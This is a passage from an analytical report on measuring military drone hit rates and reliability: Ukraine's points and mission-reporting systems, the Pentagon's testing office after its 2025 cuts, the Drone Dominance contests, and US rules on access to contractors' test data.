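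An inspector could find such faults without slowing approval much. If a quarter of a large batch is faulty, the chance that ten randomly chosen drones include at least one bad one is

1 − 0.75¹⁰ = 0.94

or 94%. Checking ten radios on a bench takes hours, so Ukraine could keep the two-week approval and still catch a good part of what Jajcay's team found at the front.

### Points for filmed hits

Since August 2025, units have earned "ePoints" for confirmed hits and exchanged them for equipment on a government website, Brave1 Market. Digital State UA's *Ukraine's Brave1 Market* reports that the first order reached the front in six days. Each claim needs at least two supporting videos, according to *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026), a Washington Post article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. In one April case, the attack drone's video cut out as it reached a Russian soldier,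 and a surveillance drone then filmed the body. Units submit their evidence through DELTA, the armed forces' shared online map and database of the battlefield.

An enemy infantryman was worth 12 points in 2025. An enemy drone pilot is now worth twice as much as an infantryman, but the government keeps the full list of point values secret. About 95% of drone units had joined the points scheme by April 2026, according to The Kyiv Independent. The defence ministry reported in *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market* that the equipment ordered with points in less than a year was worth more than 33 billion hryvnias.

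Units earn points for hits, however many drones they launch, so the points don't measure reliability. A unit that launches 100 drones and hits 30 targets earns more than one that launches 50 and hits 25, even though the first unit's drones hit less often. The market partly corrects for this, because a unit that wastes drones has to spend more of its points replacing them. Crews also know how many drones they have used, even if nobody sends that number to Kyiv, so they can choose sensibly between two models without publishing a hit rate for either.

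In January 2026 the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that the ePoints data were not enough and ordered every crew to enter data about its operations in a new system, Mission Control. The ministry announced the order in *Mykhailo Fedorov signs order to launch Mission Control*. The system covers reconnaissance, minelaying, supply and evacuation flights as well as strikes, and by early March it held more than 150,000 reports. The ministry intends to use the data in procurement decisions.

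Mission Control could supply the number of attempted missions, which the strike videos don't show. But the ministry describes the entries as reports on "completed missions", so it is unclear whether a drone that never left the ground gets one. Units also keep write-off records for drones that they have used up, lost or damaged beyond repair. An auditor could compare those records with the confirmed hits to find the drones that disappeared without hitting anything.

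Commanders from battalion level up to the General Staff and the ministry can see the Mission Control data, according to the ministry's *Two months since the launch of Mission Control within the DELTA ecosystem*. Access to the rest of DELTA depends on a user's role and mission. James Andreasen, an American Army pilot who spent six months with the mission supporting Ukraine, wrote for the Modern War Institute at West Point that a drone crew, an analyst and a commander can all open the same entry, watch the video and contact whoever reported it.

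Ukraine publishes totals of drone strikes, but these don't give a hit rate. Drones struck nearly 820,000 targets in 2025, according to the President of Ukraine, and UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sets New Record With Over 51,000 Verified Strikes Against Russian Troops* gives the count for November 2026. Dividing the 820,000 by the nearly three million FPV drones that, according to the Institute for the Study of War, Ukraine produced in 2025 gives 27%. This isn't a hit rate because reusable bombers struck some of the targets, crews may need several drones for one target, and many of the drones built that year may not have flown in it. Like Anduril, Ukraine has a good reason to withhold its hit rates, which would show Russia where its jamming works.

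### Hit rates with and without terminal guidance

The best-known figures come from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 CSIS paper based on dozens of interviews with officials, soldiers and manufacturers. It is the source of the estimate that Steckler cites. Jajcay kept statistics on his own team. The rate for the Bumblebee, a small strike drone from a company founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, comes from a sales pamphlet that the New York Times obtained (DroneXL, 2026).

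| Drones | Published rate | Who measured it | Attempts | Do aborted flights count? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPV, most missions | 10–15% | Operators' estimates | No count published | Unclear | CSIS |
| FPV, highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | Operators' estimates | No count published | Unclear | CSIS |
| FPV, one team, 2024–25 | 43%, or 20–30% | A team member's records | Six months; no count published | Not in the 43%; yes in the 20–30% | Jajcay |
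| With autonomous navigation | 70–80% | Estimates by soldiers and companies | No count published | Unclear | CSIS |
| With TFL-1, first trial | 100% | The unit testing it | 10 launches | Unclear | Velhan |
| With TFL-1, in combat | About 50% | A pilot in the Nemesis brigade | 20 strikes | Unclear | Velhan |
| Bumblebee | Over 70% | The maker | No count published | Unclear | DroneXL |

Jajcay's figures are the most useful because he explains what they count. In 43% of sorties, the drone reached the right target, hit it and exploded. In about another 10%, it hit the target but the warhead failed, so counting every hit as a success would give about 53%. The rate drops to 20–30% if the total includes missions that commanders requested but the team declined because of weather, faults or interference. That implies the team declined between 30% and just over half of all requests. Most of its sorties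 were also against targets that another weapon had already struck, so even a confirmed hit may have added little.

CSIS's 70–80% figure is harder to interpret. Several interviewees from different organisations agreed on it, but they may have been repeating a number already circulating. In 2024 GZERO Media's *Ukraine aims to produce game-changing drones* quoted a forecast that AI could raise hit rates from 30–50% to 80%. The low precision Steckler noted means soldiers expect these drones to strike within a "reasonable radius", usually hitting a tank somewhere but not necessarily where its armour is thin.

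The size of the improvement depends on which pilots the drone is compared with. CSIS writes that strikes become three to four times more likely to succeed, which fits a starting rate of 20%. From a starting rate of 10%, they would become seven or eight times more likely to succeed. For the highly skilled pilots, who already hit 30–50% of the time, the increase would be between 1.4 and 2.7 times. The Fourth Law's chief executive told Litnarovych that the TFL-1 makes strikes two to four times more effective, without saying for which pilots.

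Jajcay's records allow a rough check. Enemy jamming brought down 31% of his team's sorties. If terminal guidance had steered all of those drones into their targets, and warheads had failed at the same rate as before, the success rate would have risen from 43% to about 68%. So a rate of 70–80% is possible for a team like his, but the guidance would have to get nearly every jammed drone to its target and fix some other problems too.

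The TFL-1 hit 10 times out of 10 in the trial but only 10 out of 20 in combat, probably because combat conditions were harder. The 95% confidence intervals are 69% to 100% for the trial and 27% to 73% for combat. If the module had been equally good in both series, all ten misses would have fallen in the combat series by chance only about once in 163 times. An engineer quoted by Velhan called reliable AI guidance "extremely difficult", especially for recognising soldiers on foot.

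People who have watched these drones disagree about how much the software helps. Trench Art replied to Jajcay that AI guidance had since largely solved the jamming problem. Andreasen reported in 2026 that experienced pilots often prefer to fly the final attack by hand because they get more kills that way. A pilot can notice when the software has locked on to the wrong feature. Both accounts can be right if guidance mainly helps when the link is failing or the pilot is inexperienced.

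That pattern would also distort the statistics. Suppose pilots hit 70% of targets by hand when the link is clear. Under jamming, they hit 10% by hand and 50% with the software, so they use the software only then. The records would show a 70% hit rate for pilots and 50% for the software, even though the software made hits five times as likely in the attacks where crews used it. A fair comparison would require crews to choose at random, in similar attacks, whether to switch it on. None of the rates in the table comes from such a trial.

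Weak evidence may be enough for a unit to buy a cheap autonomy module, but an expensive one calls for a proper count of hits and misses. Jajcay puts the cost of an FPV sortie at about $500, so at a 43% hit rate each hit costs about $1,160. A $100 module pays for itself if the hit rate rises to 52%. At $300, the price Steckler gives for The Fourth Law's modules, the rate would have to reach 69%.

### What the cameras miss

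Video can prove that a drone hit its target, but a hit rate calculated from videos can be badly wrong. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones. Thirty hit on camera, 30 miss on camera and 40 disappear without usable video. An analyst who watches all the footage sees 30 hits in 60 attacks, or 50%. If the 40 missing drones all failed, the real rate is 30%.

More footage does not correct the error, because the error comes from which drones left a video. With 100,000 launches in the same proportions, the analyst would calculate a 95% confidence interval of 49.6% to 50.4%, but the real rate would still be 30%.

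The same bias can reverse a comparison between two drones. For example, a second model might send its video through an optical fibre and so keep its picture to the end of each flight. If it hits 40 times in 100 launches, all 60 failures are on film. The footage would then show a hit rate of 40% for this drone and 50% for the first, so a buyer who relied on video would choose the first, even though it hits less often.

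A drone with terminal guidance can still hit something after losing its link. If 15 of the 40 missing drones did so, the first model's real rate would be 45%. Without more information, it could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. A second drone can sometimes film the impact, but the footage may not show what damage was done. In a New York Times account reproduced by the AI Incident Database, a Bumblebee flew into the outer wall of a building. Another drone streamed the explosion, but the crew could not tell whether the blast had harmed the soldiers inside.

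Footage submitted for points is even more selective, because a miss earns nothing. For an honest count, a unit has to list all launches and report the missing drones separately, so that readers can work out the lowest and highest possible hit rates.

### Half a million hours of video

Strike videos are also used to train AI. Ukraine and its partners train models on the verified clips in DELTA, according to *More than 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems and other equipment delivered*, a Ukrainian news report. In June 2026, *Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage* (Hale, 2026) reported that the company Enabled Intelligence would use 500,000 hours of Ukrainian drone video to train AI for drones. CSIS describes a more guarded arrangement, in which the military selects relevant data and lets companies train their models inside a protected military environment.

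Engineers can also test recognition software on old footage. They keep footage from some flights out of the training data, have people mark every vehicle in it, then run the software and count the vehicles it finds and its false detections. They should hold back whole flights, because neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical and software trained on one will easily recognise the next.

Ukraine's Avengers system, which searches live drone video for military equipment, finds 70% of visible enemy vehicles, according to ministry figures that Andreasen cites. This is a useful measure of recognition, but he gives no false alarm rate. The figure also leaves out vehicles hidden so well that no human marked them in the video.

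Recorded video is a poor test of guidance software. The software cannot steer a recorded flight, so every frame shows the view from the human pilot's flight path. Even if the software would have drifted off the target, the footage keeps the target in view.

Combat footage shows even less about why drones crash. The picture may freeze because of jamming, a flat battery or a broken transmitter, and the last frame can look the same in each case. A drone that never takes off leaves no combat footage. Engineers need data from the motor, battery and radio to separate these causes, but when a strike drone explodes, they lose any data it has not already sent back.

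Steckler mentions that the self-driving car company Waymo also has more than 500,000 hours of data. Waymo recorded its data in the places where its cars are supposed to drive. Some of the Ukrainian footage becomes outdated quickly because both armies at the front keep changing their camouflage and decoys, and CSIS found that developers have to keep retraining their models.

### When the drone picks the target

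DroneXL (2026) stresses that a human still picks the target with the TFL-1. If the guidance fails, the crew usually loses a cheap drone and knows that something went wrong. Steckler argues that Ukraine's approach suits such drones but not fully autonomous ones, whose failures are more serious. The soldier's rule of no longer using whatever goes bad works because the person who suffers the failure also chooses the next drone, but a farmer whose tractor is mistaken for an armoured vehicle has no say in which drones the brigade orders.

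A brigade may never find out that its drone hit the wrong target, because a drone that selects its own target after losing its link sends back no picture. Even when a unit has video of a mistaken strike, such as one on a tractor, it has little reason to submit it. *Updated e-Points system*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes rewards for destroyed targets and for innovative tactics, but mentions no deduction for hitting the wrong thing. The officials who check the videos could still catch some mistakes, though a strike without video would get less scrutiny.

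A single unit is also unlikely to see rare errors. If software attacks a civilian vehicle once in 1,000 strikes, a brigade that makes 100 strikes has a 90% chance of seeing no such error. In 51,000 strikes, the number Ukraine verified against troops in November, the same software would make about 50 such errors. A national database covering that many strikes could measure the error rate, provided that crews have to report every strike and someone checks what each one hit. Ukraine is closer to having such a database than most countries.

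A drone with a good record at the front may be less reliable in a village, where there are fewer tanks and more tractors. For example, software might recognise 90% of tanks and mistake 2% of tractors for tanks. It would pick out 90 tanks and two tractors from 100 of each. The same software would pick out nine tanks and 20 tractors from ten tanks and 1,000 tractors, so more than two-thirds of its targets would be wrong.

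Having a human pilot doesn't guarantee restraint either. The Institute for the Study of War notes that FPV pilots can see what they are about to hit, yet Russian pilots have struck plainly civilian targets so often that people call it a "human safari". But a pilot can choose to turn away from a tractor, and investigators can ask who was flying.

The ministry's summary of Ukraine's approval rules treats uncrewed systems as one category, with no allowance for this difference. CSIS found in 2025 that Ukrainian law did not define autonomous weapons. The government could keep the two-week route for piloted drones and require more evidence before software may choose targets.

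Crews could collect much of that evidence without taking the risk. They would run the target-selection software on drones flown by people, where it would control nothing and only record each object it would have attacked. Reviewers would compare its choices with the pilots' and check both against the video. They would need about 3,000 choices to have a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 1,000 choices. The flights would have to take place where tractors are as common as they will be when the drone is in service.

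## The Pentagon's testing office after the cuts of 2025

Ukraine relies on soldiers to find out which drones work. American law instead requires an office that neither builds nor buys expensive weapons to evaluate them before full production. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut that office's civilian posts by three-quarters. The Pentagon buys many of its cheap strike drones through contests in which soldiers fly them and the makers of the highest-scoring drones get the largest orders.

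### An examiner inside the Pentagon

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 because lawmakers distrusted tests that the armed services ran on weapons they already wanted to buy. The services still run most of the tests, but the testing office approves their plans, observes the trials and sends its own evaluation to the defence secretary and Congress. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says these duties are meant to ensure that weapons work in combat "regardless of the competing acquisition priorities".

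The legal requirement applies to major programmes, which Congress defines mainly by cost. The Pentagon can buy small first batches of these weapons, but it can't start full production until operational testing is complete and the director has reported. The office can also oversee cheaper programmes if they attract strong interest from Congress or the Pentagon, or provide a critical capability. Its oversight list therefore includes helmets, a machine-gun cartridge and the Navy's payroll system.

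In the year to September 2025, the Pentagon's testing office judged whether 13 systems were "suitable", which covers reliability, maintenance, safety and training. Only three fully passed. Over the previous nine years, 77 of 159 (48%) had passed, so about half of the weapons still had significant problems when soldiers tested them. At that pass rate, three or fewer of 13 systems would pass by chance about 6% of the time, so one bad year is weak evidence that weapons are getting worse.

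### From 126 posts to 30

Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the office, and that these slowed the delivery of weapons. He estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. He cut the office's civilian posts from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30. The estimated saving works out to over $3 million for each of the 96 posts cut, so the job cuts can't account for most of it. The rest presumably came from support contracts and other spending.

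The argument about duplication has some merit. The services have their own professional testers, and it takes time for a second set of officials to check their plans. During a war, delay can kill more people than a flawed weapon. But any second opinion duplicates some work, and Congress wanted one because the services were testing weapons they were also buying.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the cuts had streamlined some processes but reduced the testing office's capacity to oversee tests. The testing office's action officers, who each follow particular weapons, told the auditors that they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. According to Breaking Defense, one of the gaps was in electronic warfare. Jamming, a form of electronic warfare, is the most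 common reason a drone's results at the front differ from its results on a test range.

Work on a support contract also stopped, which disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months. A contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, manages the collection of data the office relies on, and GAO suggested considering whether the Pentagon needs its own.

The testing office's oversight list almost certainly had 173 weapons programmes left after about 90 were removed. GAO's table has 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 and 173 in 2025. The testing office also counted 173 on 30 September 2025, and the list it printed has nearly 170 entries. Breaking Defense, however, reported that the list had 173 programmes in May 2025 and that the office then removed 90, which would leave 83.

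Not every removal from the list reduces scrutiny. Some programmes had merged, and the Pentagon had cancelled others. A family of Army trucks left in March 2025, two months before Hegseth's order, because its testing was complete. In other cases the office decided that oversight was no longer necessary.

The office has since regained some staff. The civilian posts in GAO's table add up to 45 in January 2026, though the air warfare team still had only 6, compared with 14 before the cuts. A rough measure of workload, the number of listed programmes per civilian post, rose from 2.1 (265 ÷ 126) before the cuts to 3.8 (173 ÷ 45) afterwards, even though the list had shrunk by a third.

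Publication dates suggest that output fell too. The office published 28 system evaluations in fiscal year 2025, 23 of them in the eight months through May (about 2.9 a month) and five in the four months after the cuts (1.25 a month). Test schedules vary, and one year is a short record, so some of the drop may be unrelated to staffing.

GAO's evidence on the consequences for soldiers is weaker. The action officers warned that weapons could now reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". They know the work best, but they also have an interest in a larger office. GAO's published summary doesn't name a weapon that reached troops with a fault the old office would have caught, though such a case would be hard to find so soon after the cuts. Having fewer examiners makes it less likely that anyone outside the programme records how often a drone crashes, though it doesn't make the drone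 crash more often.

### Leaving the list by changing the route

The Pentagon also has faster ways to buy weapons. The best known, the middle tier of acquisition, is meant to produce a working prototype or put a weapon into service within about five years. The usual legal rules for major programmes don't automatically apply to it. GAO described it as a growing area within the Pentagon. Action officers told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid some tests, and GAO asked whether Congress needs to require oversight explicitly.

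The testing office has already removed one drone programme from its oversight list, the Army's Air Launched Effects. These are small drones that an aircraft releases to find air defences, act as decoys or attack. A group of them is supposed to share out tasks and carry on without an operator's direct intervention. The prototype uses a launch canister for Anduril's Altius. The office began overseeing the programme in February 2023. The Army planned an operational demonstration for the summer of 2024 but cancelled it because the technology was immature. In July 2025 the Army moved the programme from the middle tier, a fast acquisition route, to an even faster one for urgent needs, and the office stopped overseeing it.

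The Army had a reasonable motive, since the new route lets it issue a version, learn from soldiers and issue a better one. Nothing in the office's account suggests that the Army was trying to avoid a test, but outside scrutiny of a highly autonomous drone still ended before the drone had an operational demonstration.

### The drones that remain

The 2025 report has chapters on two other drones, both large. One is the MQ-4C Triton, a Navy surveillance aircraft. A Triton crashed during the war with Iran. The aircraft's formal operational test should have begun in January 2023 but had still not started, because of faults in the equipment that intercepts signals. The Navy has nevertheless put five newer configurations into service without operational tests of their effectiveness or suitability. DOT&E judged that an earlier version's reliability, availability and ease of maintenance were "not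 likely to sustain the planned operational tempo". The report gives no failure rate, and the latest assessment is classified.

The MQ-25 Stingray is a drone that will refuel fighters from an aircraft carrier. The Navy wanted to base a decision to start production partly on flights by a prototype that Boeing owned, operated and paid for. The testing office rejected those flights as inadequate evidence. The prototype differed from the production design in its structure, fuel system and communications, and Boeing had flown it from a different ground station. The office's staff had not observed the flights. The office concluded that there wasn't enough data to judge the drone.

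Outsiders can rarely make this kind of objection about the HX-2 or the V-BAT, because they don't know which version flew or who was at the controls. To make it, the office needed access to the design and someone with time to compare two aircraft, but not a crash count.

The oversight list also includes the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, jet drones that will fly alongside crewed fighters, but the report has no chapter on them. The list includes no small strike drones, so a cartridge can get more independent scrutiny than a drone that carries a warhead and steers itself. The list dates from September 2025, before the first Drone Dominance contest, so the office may have added small drones since.

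### Rules for weapons with AI

Pentagon policy requires tests even for weapons that the office doesn't oversee. The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomy in weapons, requires realistic developmental and operational tests of both autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Testers have to find out whether the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts, and whether failures that could lead to unintended attacks are unlikely enough. If the software changes later, they have to check that the change hasn't broken anything important.

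The directive sets no minimum hit rate and no maximum rate of misidentification. It requires stronger evidence where a failure could cause more harm, which is sensible for a policy that covers everything from small drones to ship defences. But two services could apply it in good faith and accept very different error rates. The testing office judges whether a weapon meets the standard only if that weapon is on its list.

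Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The officials must review the test plans at the first stage and the test results at the second. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy defence secretary can waive this review, except for the legal part, but the general duty to test still applies.

Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior review. A drone with terminal guidance that flies to a target its pilot chose normally counts as semi-autonomous. If a software update later lets it choose its own target, it becomes an autonomous weapon under the directive, even though its airframe, camera and warhead are the same. Someone then has to notice that the update changed the drone's legal category.

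The testing office's manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems, numbered 5000.101, dates from December 2024. It gives procedures for operational tests and for live-fire tests, which examine how weapons destroy targets and survive attacks. Under the manual, testing continues after a system enters service, because retraining can change how the software behaves. The manual may change, because DOT&E announced in March 2026 that it would re-examine and overhaul its testing policy, guidance and manuals to suit Hegseth's faster purchasing.

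As part of this, the office wants to use data from a weapon's whole life, including the contractor's tests and early use by troops. That could help supply the many trials that AI needs. But contractors choose the version, the conditions and the crew for their own tests, which creates the same danger the office identified in the MQ-25. Combining their flights with the troops' makes sense only if someone checks how comparable they are. The office wrote that this work needs experts in software and data analysis, and that it would study which skills the recent staff cuts had removed.

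### Contests with a public leaderboard

The Drone Dominance programme is a $1.1 billion effort to buy more than 200,000 small strike drones by 2027. Each phase begins with a contest called a Gauntlet. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, says it wants "lethal, artificial intelligence-enabled" drones.

Gauntlet 1 took place at Fort Benning, Georgia, in February and March 2026. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners*, soldiers received two hours of training on each drone and then had to find and attack a stationary target up to 10 km away. A second mission took place in an urban setting. Each team used up ten drones. Evaluators recorded strike accuracy, setup time and the time needed to find the target. Company pilots, not soldiers, flew an optional test with live warheads.

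The final score combined results from the two missions with soldiers' ratings and the maker's production capacity, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1*. Skycutter, a British company working with Ukraine's Skyfall, won with 99.3 points for a drone that trails an optical fibre. The American company Neros came second with 87.5.

Readers can't work out a drone's hit rate from a total score of 99.3, because the total also includes soldiers' ratings and production. Suppose missions counted for half of the score and the other two for a quarter each. A drone with 60 points for its missions and full marks for the rest would then get 80, the same as a drone that scored 80 in everything and was much better at hitting targets. A buyer who needs 30,000 drones in five months still has good reason to consider production.

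Ten drones per team would also be too few to establish reliability. Even ten hits in ten attempts would show only that the hit rate is at least 74%, at 95% confidence. Travis Metz, who ran the programme, acknowledged that weather and differences between operators had affected the results, according to Autonomy Global's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat*. He found that soldiers' answers to one question, "Would you take this drone to battle?", correlated with all the other data. That may be because soldiers are good judges of drones, or because they preferred the drones that had just hit targets for them.

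Officials called the ranking "a snapshot of how the invited vendors performed" and not a statement about the best drones in the industry, according to DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon’s Drone Dominance Program* (2026).

Gauntlet 2 was larger and, at least as planned, much harder. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Program Qualifies 48 Companies For Gauntlet 2 Trials* describes the plans for jamming, moving targets and night missions. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports the results.

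| | Gauntlet 1 | Gauntlet 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants | 26 companies | 19 companies with 23 models |
| Flights | 10 drones used per team | 1,858 sorties |
| Soldiers' training | 2 hours | 4 days planned |
| Targets | Stationary | Moving targets planned |
| Jamming | Not tested | Continuous jamming planned |
| Night missions | Not tested | Planned |
| Target recognition by software | Not among the reported measures | Extra credit planned |
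| Published distance result | 24% of drones reached 10 km | All 11 long-distance models reached 15 km |
| Drones ordered or planned | About 30,000 | About 60,000 |

The 24% is a rare official admission of failure, and a more striking one because nobody was testing the drones against jamming. It is unclear from the announcement whether the rest ran out of battery, lost their radio link or were flown by pilots with only two hours' training.

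The comparison with Gauntlet 2 may use two different denominators. A model has reached 15 km as soon as one of its drones gets there. If the 24% refers to individual drones, it can't be compared directly with a count of models. Suppose that each of the 11 models had made ten attempts, each with a 24% chance of success. The chance that a given model succeeded at least once would be

1 − 0.76¹⁰ = 0.94

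and all 11 models would succeed about 48% of the time. The Pentagon could therefore have made the same announcement even if the drones were no better than before. But the 24% might also refer to models, since six out of 25 is 24%. In that case the improvement is clear, though readers still don't know how often each model got there.

The drones probably did improve, because they had to fly further and the companies had six months to work on them. Selection also helped, since the qualifying round in Michigan had 79 systems from 49 companies, according to UAS Vision's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*, and only 23 models flew in the main contest.

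The rankings changed considerably between March and September. Skycutter fell from first place to fourth in long-distance strike and missed the top five in close-quarters battle. Swarm Defense Technologies, XTEND and Vector, which had won no orders in Gauntlet 1, each finished in the top five of one category. A buyer who relied on the March ranking would have bought the wrong drones by September's standards. Better drones, harder missions and luck could all have contributed to the changes.

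Neros won the close-quarters category, and Perennial Autonomy, which Eric Schmidt founded, won the long-distance one. *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Pentagon ordered 14,000 drones from Neros and 8,000 from Perennial. Perennial said its drones had "proved their operational reliability under heavily contested conditions", and Neros said its Archer had terminal guidance. A high rank doesn't confirm either claim in detail, because the Archer, for example, could have won whether its software steered every final attack or none of them.

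Crediting a drone for having target recognition also does not show how often that recognition is wrong. To measure that, testers would have to put tractors, buses and decoys on the range and record every time the drone picked the wrong target.

Anyone with the contest's records could still answer many of the other questions. Gauntlet 2 averaged 81 sorties per model. If 65 of 81 attacks hit, the hit rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 88%, much narrower than the 64% to 99% for the HX-2 in Lithuania. Some sorties may not have been attacks, and flights by the same crew on the same day aren't fully independent, so the real uncertainty would be larger.

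The Pentagon could publish the total number of launches, arrivals and hits for each model across all conditions without revealing which kinds of jamming work. Gauntlet 3 should begin in spring 2027. Plans for the later rounds include more autonomy, one operator controlling several drones, and tests in heat, in cold and at high altitude.

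## Who may see a contractor's test data under American law

The Pentagon ran the Drone Dominance contests itself, so its officials can look up the results. When a drone crashes on its maker's own range, the only log may be on the company's server. Who else may see it depends on who paid to develop the drone, what the contract says and who is asking. Government buyers can often get the log if they ask for it in time, but the public usually can't.

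Suppose jamming makes a strike drone lose track of its position, and it flies into the ground four minutes after launch. The log records the software version, the satellite signal, the motor's temperature and the last commands. An engineer could use this log to find the fault, but it could also help an enemy build a better jammer.

### Who paid for the drone

The office buying the drone can demand a crash log only if a contract entitles it to. *227.7103-5 Government rights*, a section of the Pentagon's procurement rules, sets out the standard scheme for ordinary defence contracts. The scheme covers technical data, a term broad enough to include a crash log. What the government may do with the data depends mainly on who paid to develop the item.

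| Who paid for development | Government's data rights | Who outside the government may see the data |
|---|---|---|
| The government | Unlimited | Anyone, unless another law forbids it |
| Both | Government purpose rights, normally for five years, then unlimited | People who accept nondisclosure terms, and not for commercial use |
| The company | Limited | Nobody without the company's permission, except for emergency repairs, certain support contractors and foreign governments |

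Many new drone makers, including Anduril, aim for the last row by developing weapons before they have a government buyer. The definition of private money also favours companies, because development still counts as private if the company charged the costs to "indirect cost pools", according to the rule quoted in Carnegie Mellon University's guidance. These pools are overheads that a company spreads across its work, and a defence contractor can recover part of them through the prices of its government contracts. Taxpayers may therefore have paid for some of the development of a drone that legally counts as privately funded.

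When the government and a contractor share the costs, the government's rights grow with time. If the Navy and Shield AI had signed an ordinary contract for the X-BAT in 2026, the Pentagon would gain unlimited rights to data about the jointly funded parts in about 2031.

For reliability, an exception for test data matters more than any row of the table. If a contract specifies a test as part of the work, the government gets unlimited rights in the resulting data, even if the company paid for all of the drone's development. For example, if a privately developed drone crashes in a test that the Navy ordered, the Navy can share the log widely, but it may have no right to the log of a crash on one of the company's own flights.

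Rights in test data are also of no use to the government unless it receives the data, so the contract has to require delivery. A buying office that asks only for a summary report may never receive the log behind it.

### Prototype agreements

The Pentagon buys many prototypes through "other transactions", agreements that are exempt from most of the ordinary procurement rules. The Defense Innovation Unit, which ran the Alaska trial, relies on them heavily. Under an ordinary contract, the government can negotiate away some of its data rights but must keep at least limited rights. Other transactions have no such minimum, so the two sides can agree that the government gets every log, a monthly summary or nothing.

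This freedom lets the Pentagon buy from small software companies that might refuse its standard terms. But the government has the most bargaining power before it commits to a drone, when it knows least about which data it will need. Steckler warns that pressure to buy quickly could lead officials to buy without first assessing technical data. Buying the rights later costs more, since by then only one company can supply them.

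### Two years of argument over repair data

In 2025 and 2026 Congress debated technical data mainly as a question of repair. Supporters of a military "right to repair" want the armed forces to get the data they need to fix equipment without depending on its maker. Both chambers put such provisions into their drafts of the 2026 defence authorisation act, the yearly law that sets defence policy. Pentagon officials supported the provisions, but companies objected that they threatened intellectual property, and negotiators removed most of them, according to Defense Daily's *‘Right To Repair’ Reforms Mostly Stripped From Final FY ‘26 NDAA*.

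The compromise was section 805, which requires the Pentagon to build a digital inventory of its weapons' technical data, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). A House committee spokesperson said in Fox News' *Trump backed military right repair plan stripped from Congress final defense bill* that the Pentagon must also audit its contracts for missing data rights and determine whether flaws in the law or in the contracts are to blame. Neither measure gives anyone a new right to see a crash log, but they could help Pentagon offices find out which data they are already entitled to, which they must know before they can use those rights.

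The argument resumed in 2026. In June, the House Armed Services Committee adopted a right-to-repair amendment, according to Ripon Advance's *Harrigan nails down five amendments in committee-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). By late July, both chambers had bills that would expand the government's default access to technical data, according to Robertson's *Defense right to repair spurs debate over contractors' IP rights* (2026). Companies repeated their warnings, and some legal scholars answered that the provisions would still protect patents and trade secrets.

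Repair data would help outsiders judge a drone's reliability only indirectly. A manual explains how to replace a broken catapult, but not how often catapults break. Other parts of the 2027 bill deal more directly with testing. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that the two chambers had negotiated. The contents list in the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has entries on the availability of the testing office's annual reports and on a repository for test data, an idea that GAO had raised in June.

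### Other officials, foreign buyers and courts

Once the buying office has the log, data rights don't stop other government testers from seeing it, because even limited rights allow use inside the government. If the log is classified, they also need a security clearance and a reason to see it. Practical obstacles can matter more than legal ones. In 2025, for example, a halted support contract disrupted the testing office's access to test data.

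Congress has strong powers to see the log. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold some records from the public but doesn't authorize them to withhold any from Congress. A committee can ask for the log, issue a subpoena or send GAO to look. But someone in Congress first has to know what to ask for, and Defense Secretary Hegseth made that harder in October 2025. According to Steckler, he ordered Pentagon staff to send all communication with Congress through one office. Committees can still issue subpoenas, but an aide can no longer call the engineer who investigated the crash without going through that office.

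Whether a foreign customer can see test data depends on its contract and on the American government's discretion. The data-rights rules let the American government show a foreign government even limited-rights data, except detailed manufacturing data, if doing so serves American interests and the recipient needs the data for evaluation or information. Officials must first notify the company, and the recipient must accept nondisclosure terms. The American government could therefore show Romania or Taiwan the log of a crash that the US Navy had investigated, but neither could insist on seeing it. A country that buys directly from the maker gets the data it negotiated for, though the maker normally needs an export licence to send technical data abroad.

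A judge can order a company to hand over a relevant log that no government has ever seen, but only in a lawsuit. Even then, judges often let only the lawyers and experts in the case see trade secrets, and the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep military information out of court altogether. The dispute over the V-BAT's mishap reports could therefore end without the public learning what the logs contain, even if a judge does.

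### What the public can ask for

Anyone can request records from a federal agency under the Freedom of Information Act of 1966. A request generally doesn't cover a log that only the company has. If the Navy has a copy, it can withhold the log under one of several exemptions.

Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified in the interest of national defence or foreign policy. The part of the log that shows how jamming defeated the drone would be an obvious candidate for this exemption, and judges seldom overrule the military on such questions. But the agency must release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the secret material. A requester may therefore have more success asking for the number of flights and crashes than for the log itself.

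Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act protects trade secrets and "privileged or confidential" commercial or financial information that the government has obtained from someone else. The Supreme Court greatly broadened the exemption in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop earned from food stamps. The department released the shops' names and addresses but withheld their sales figures.

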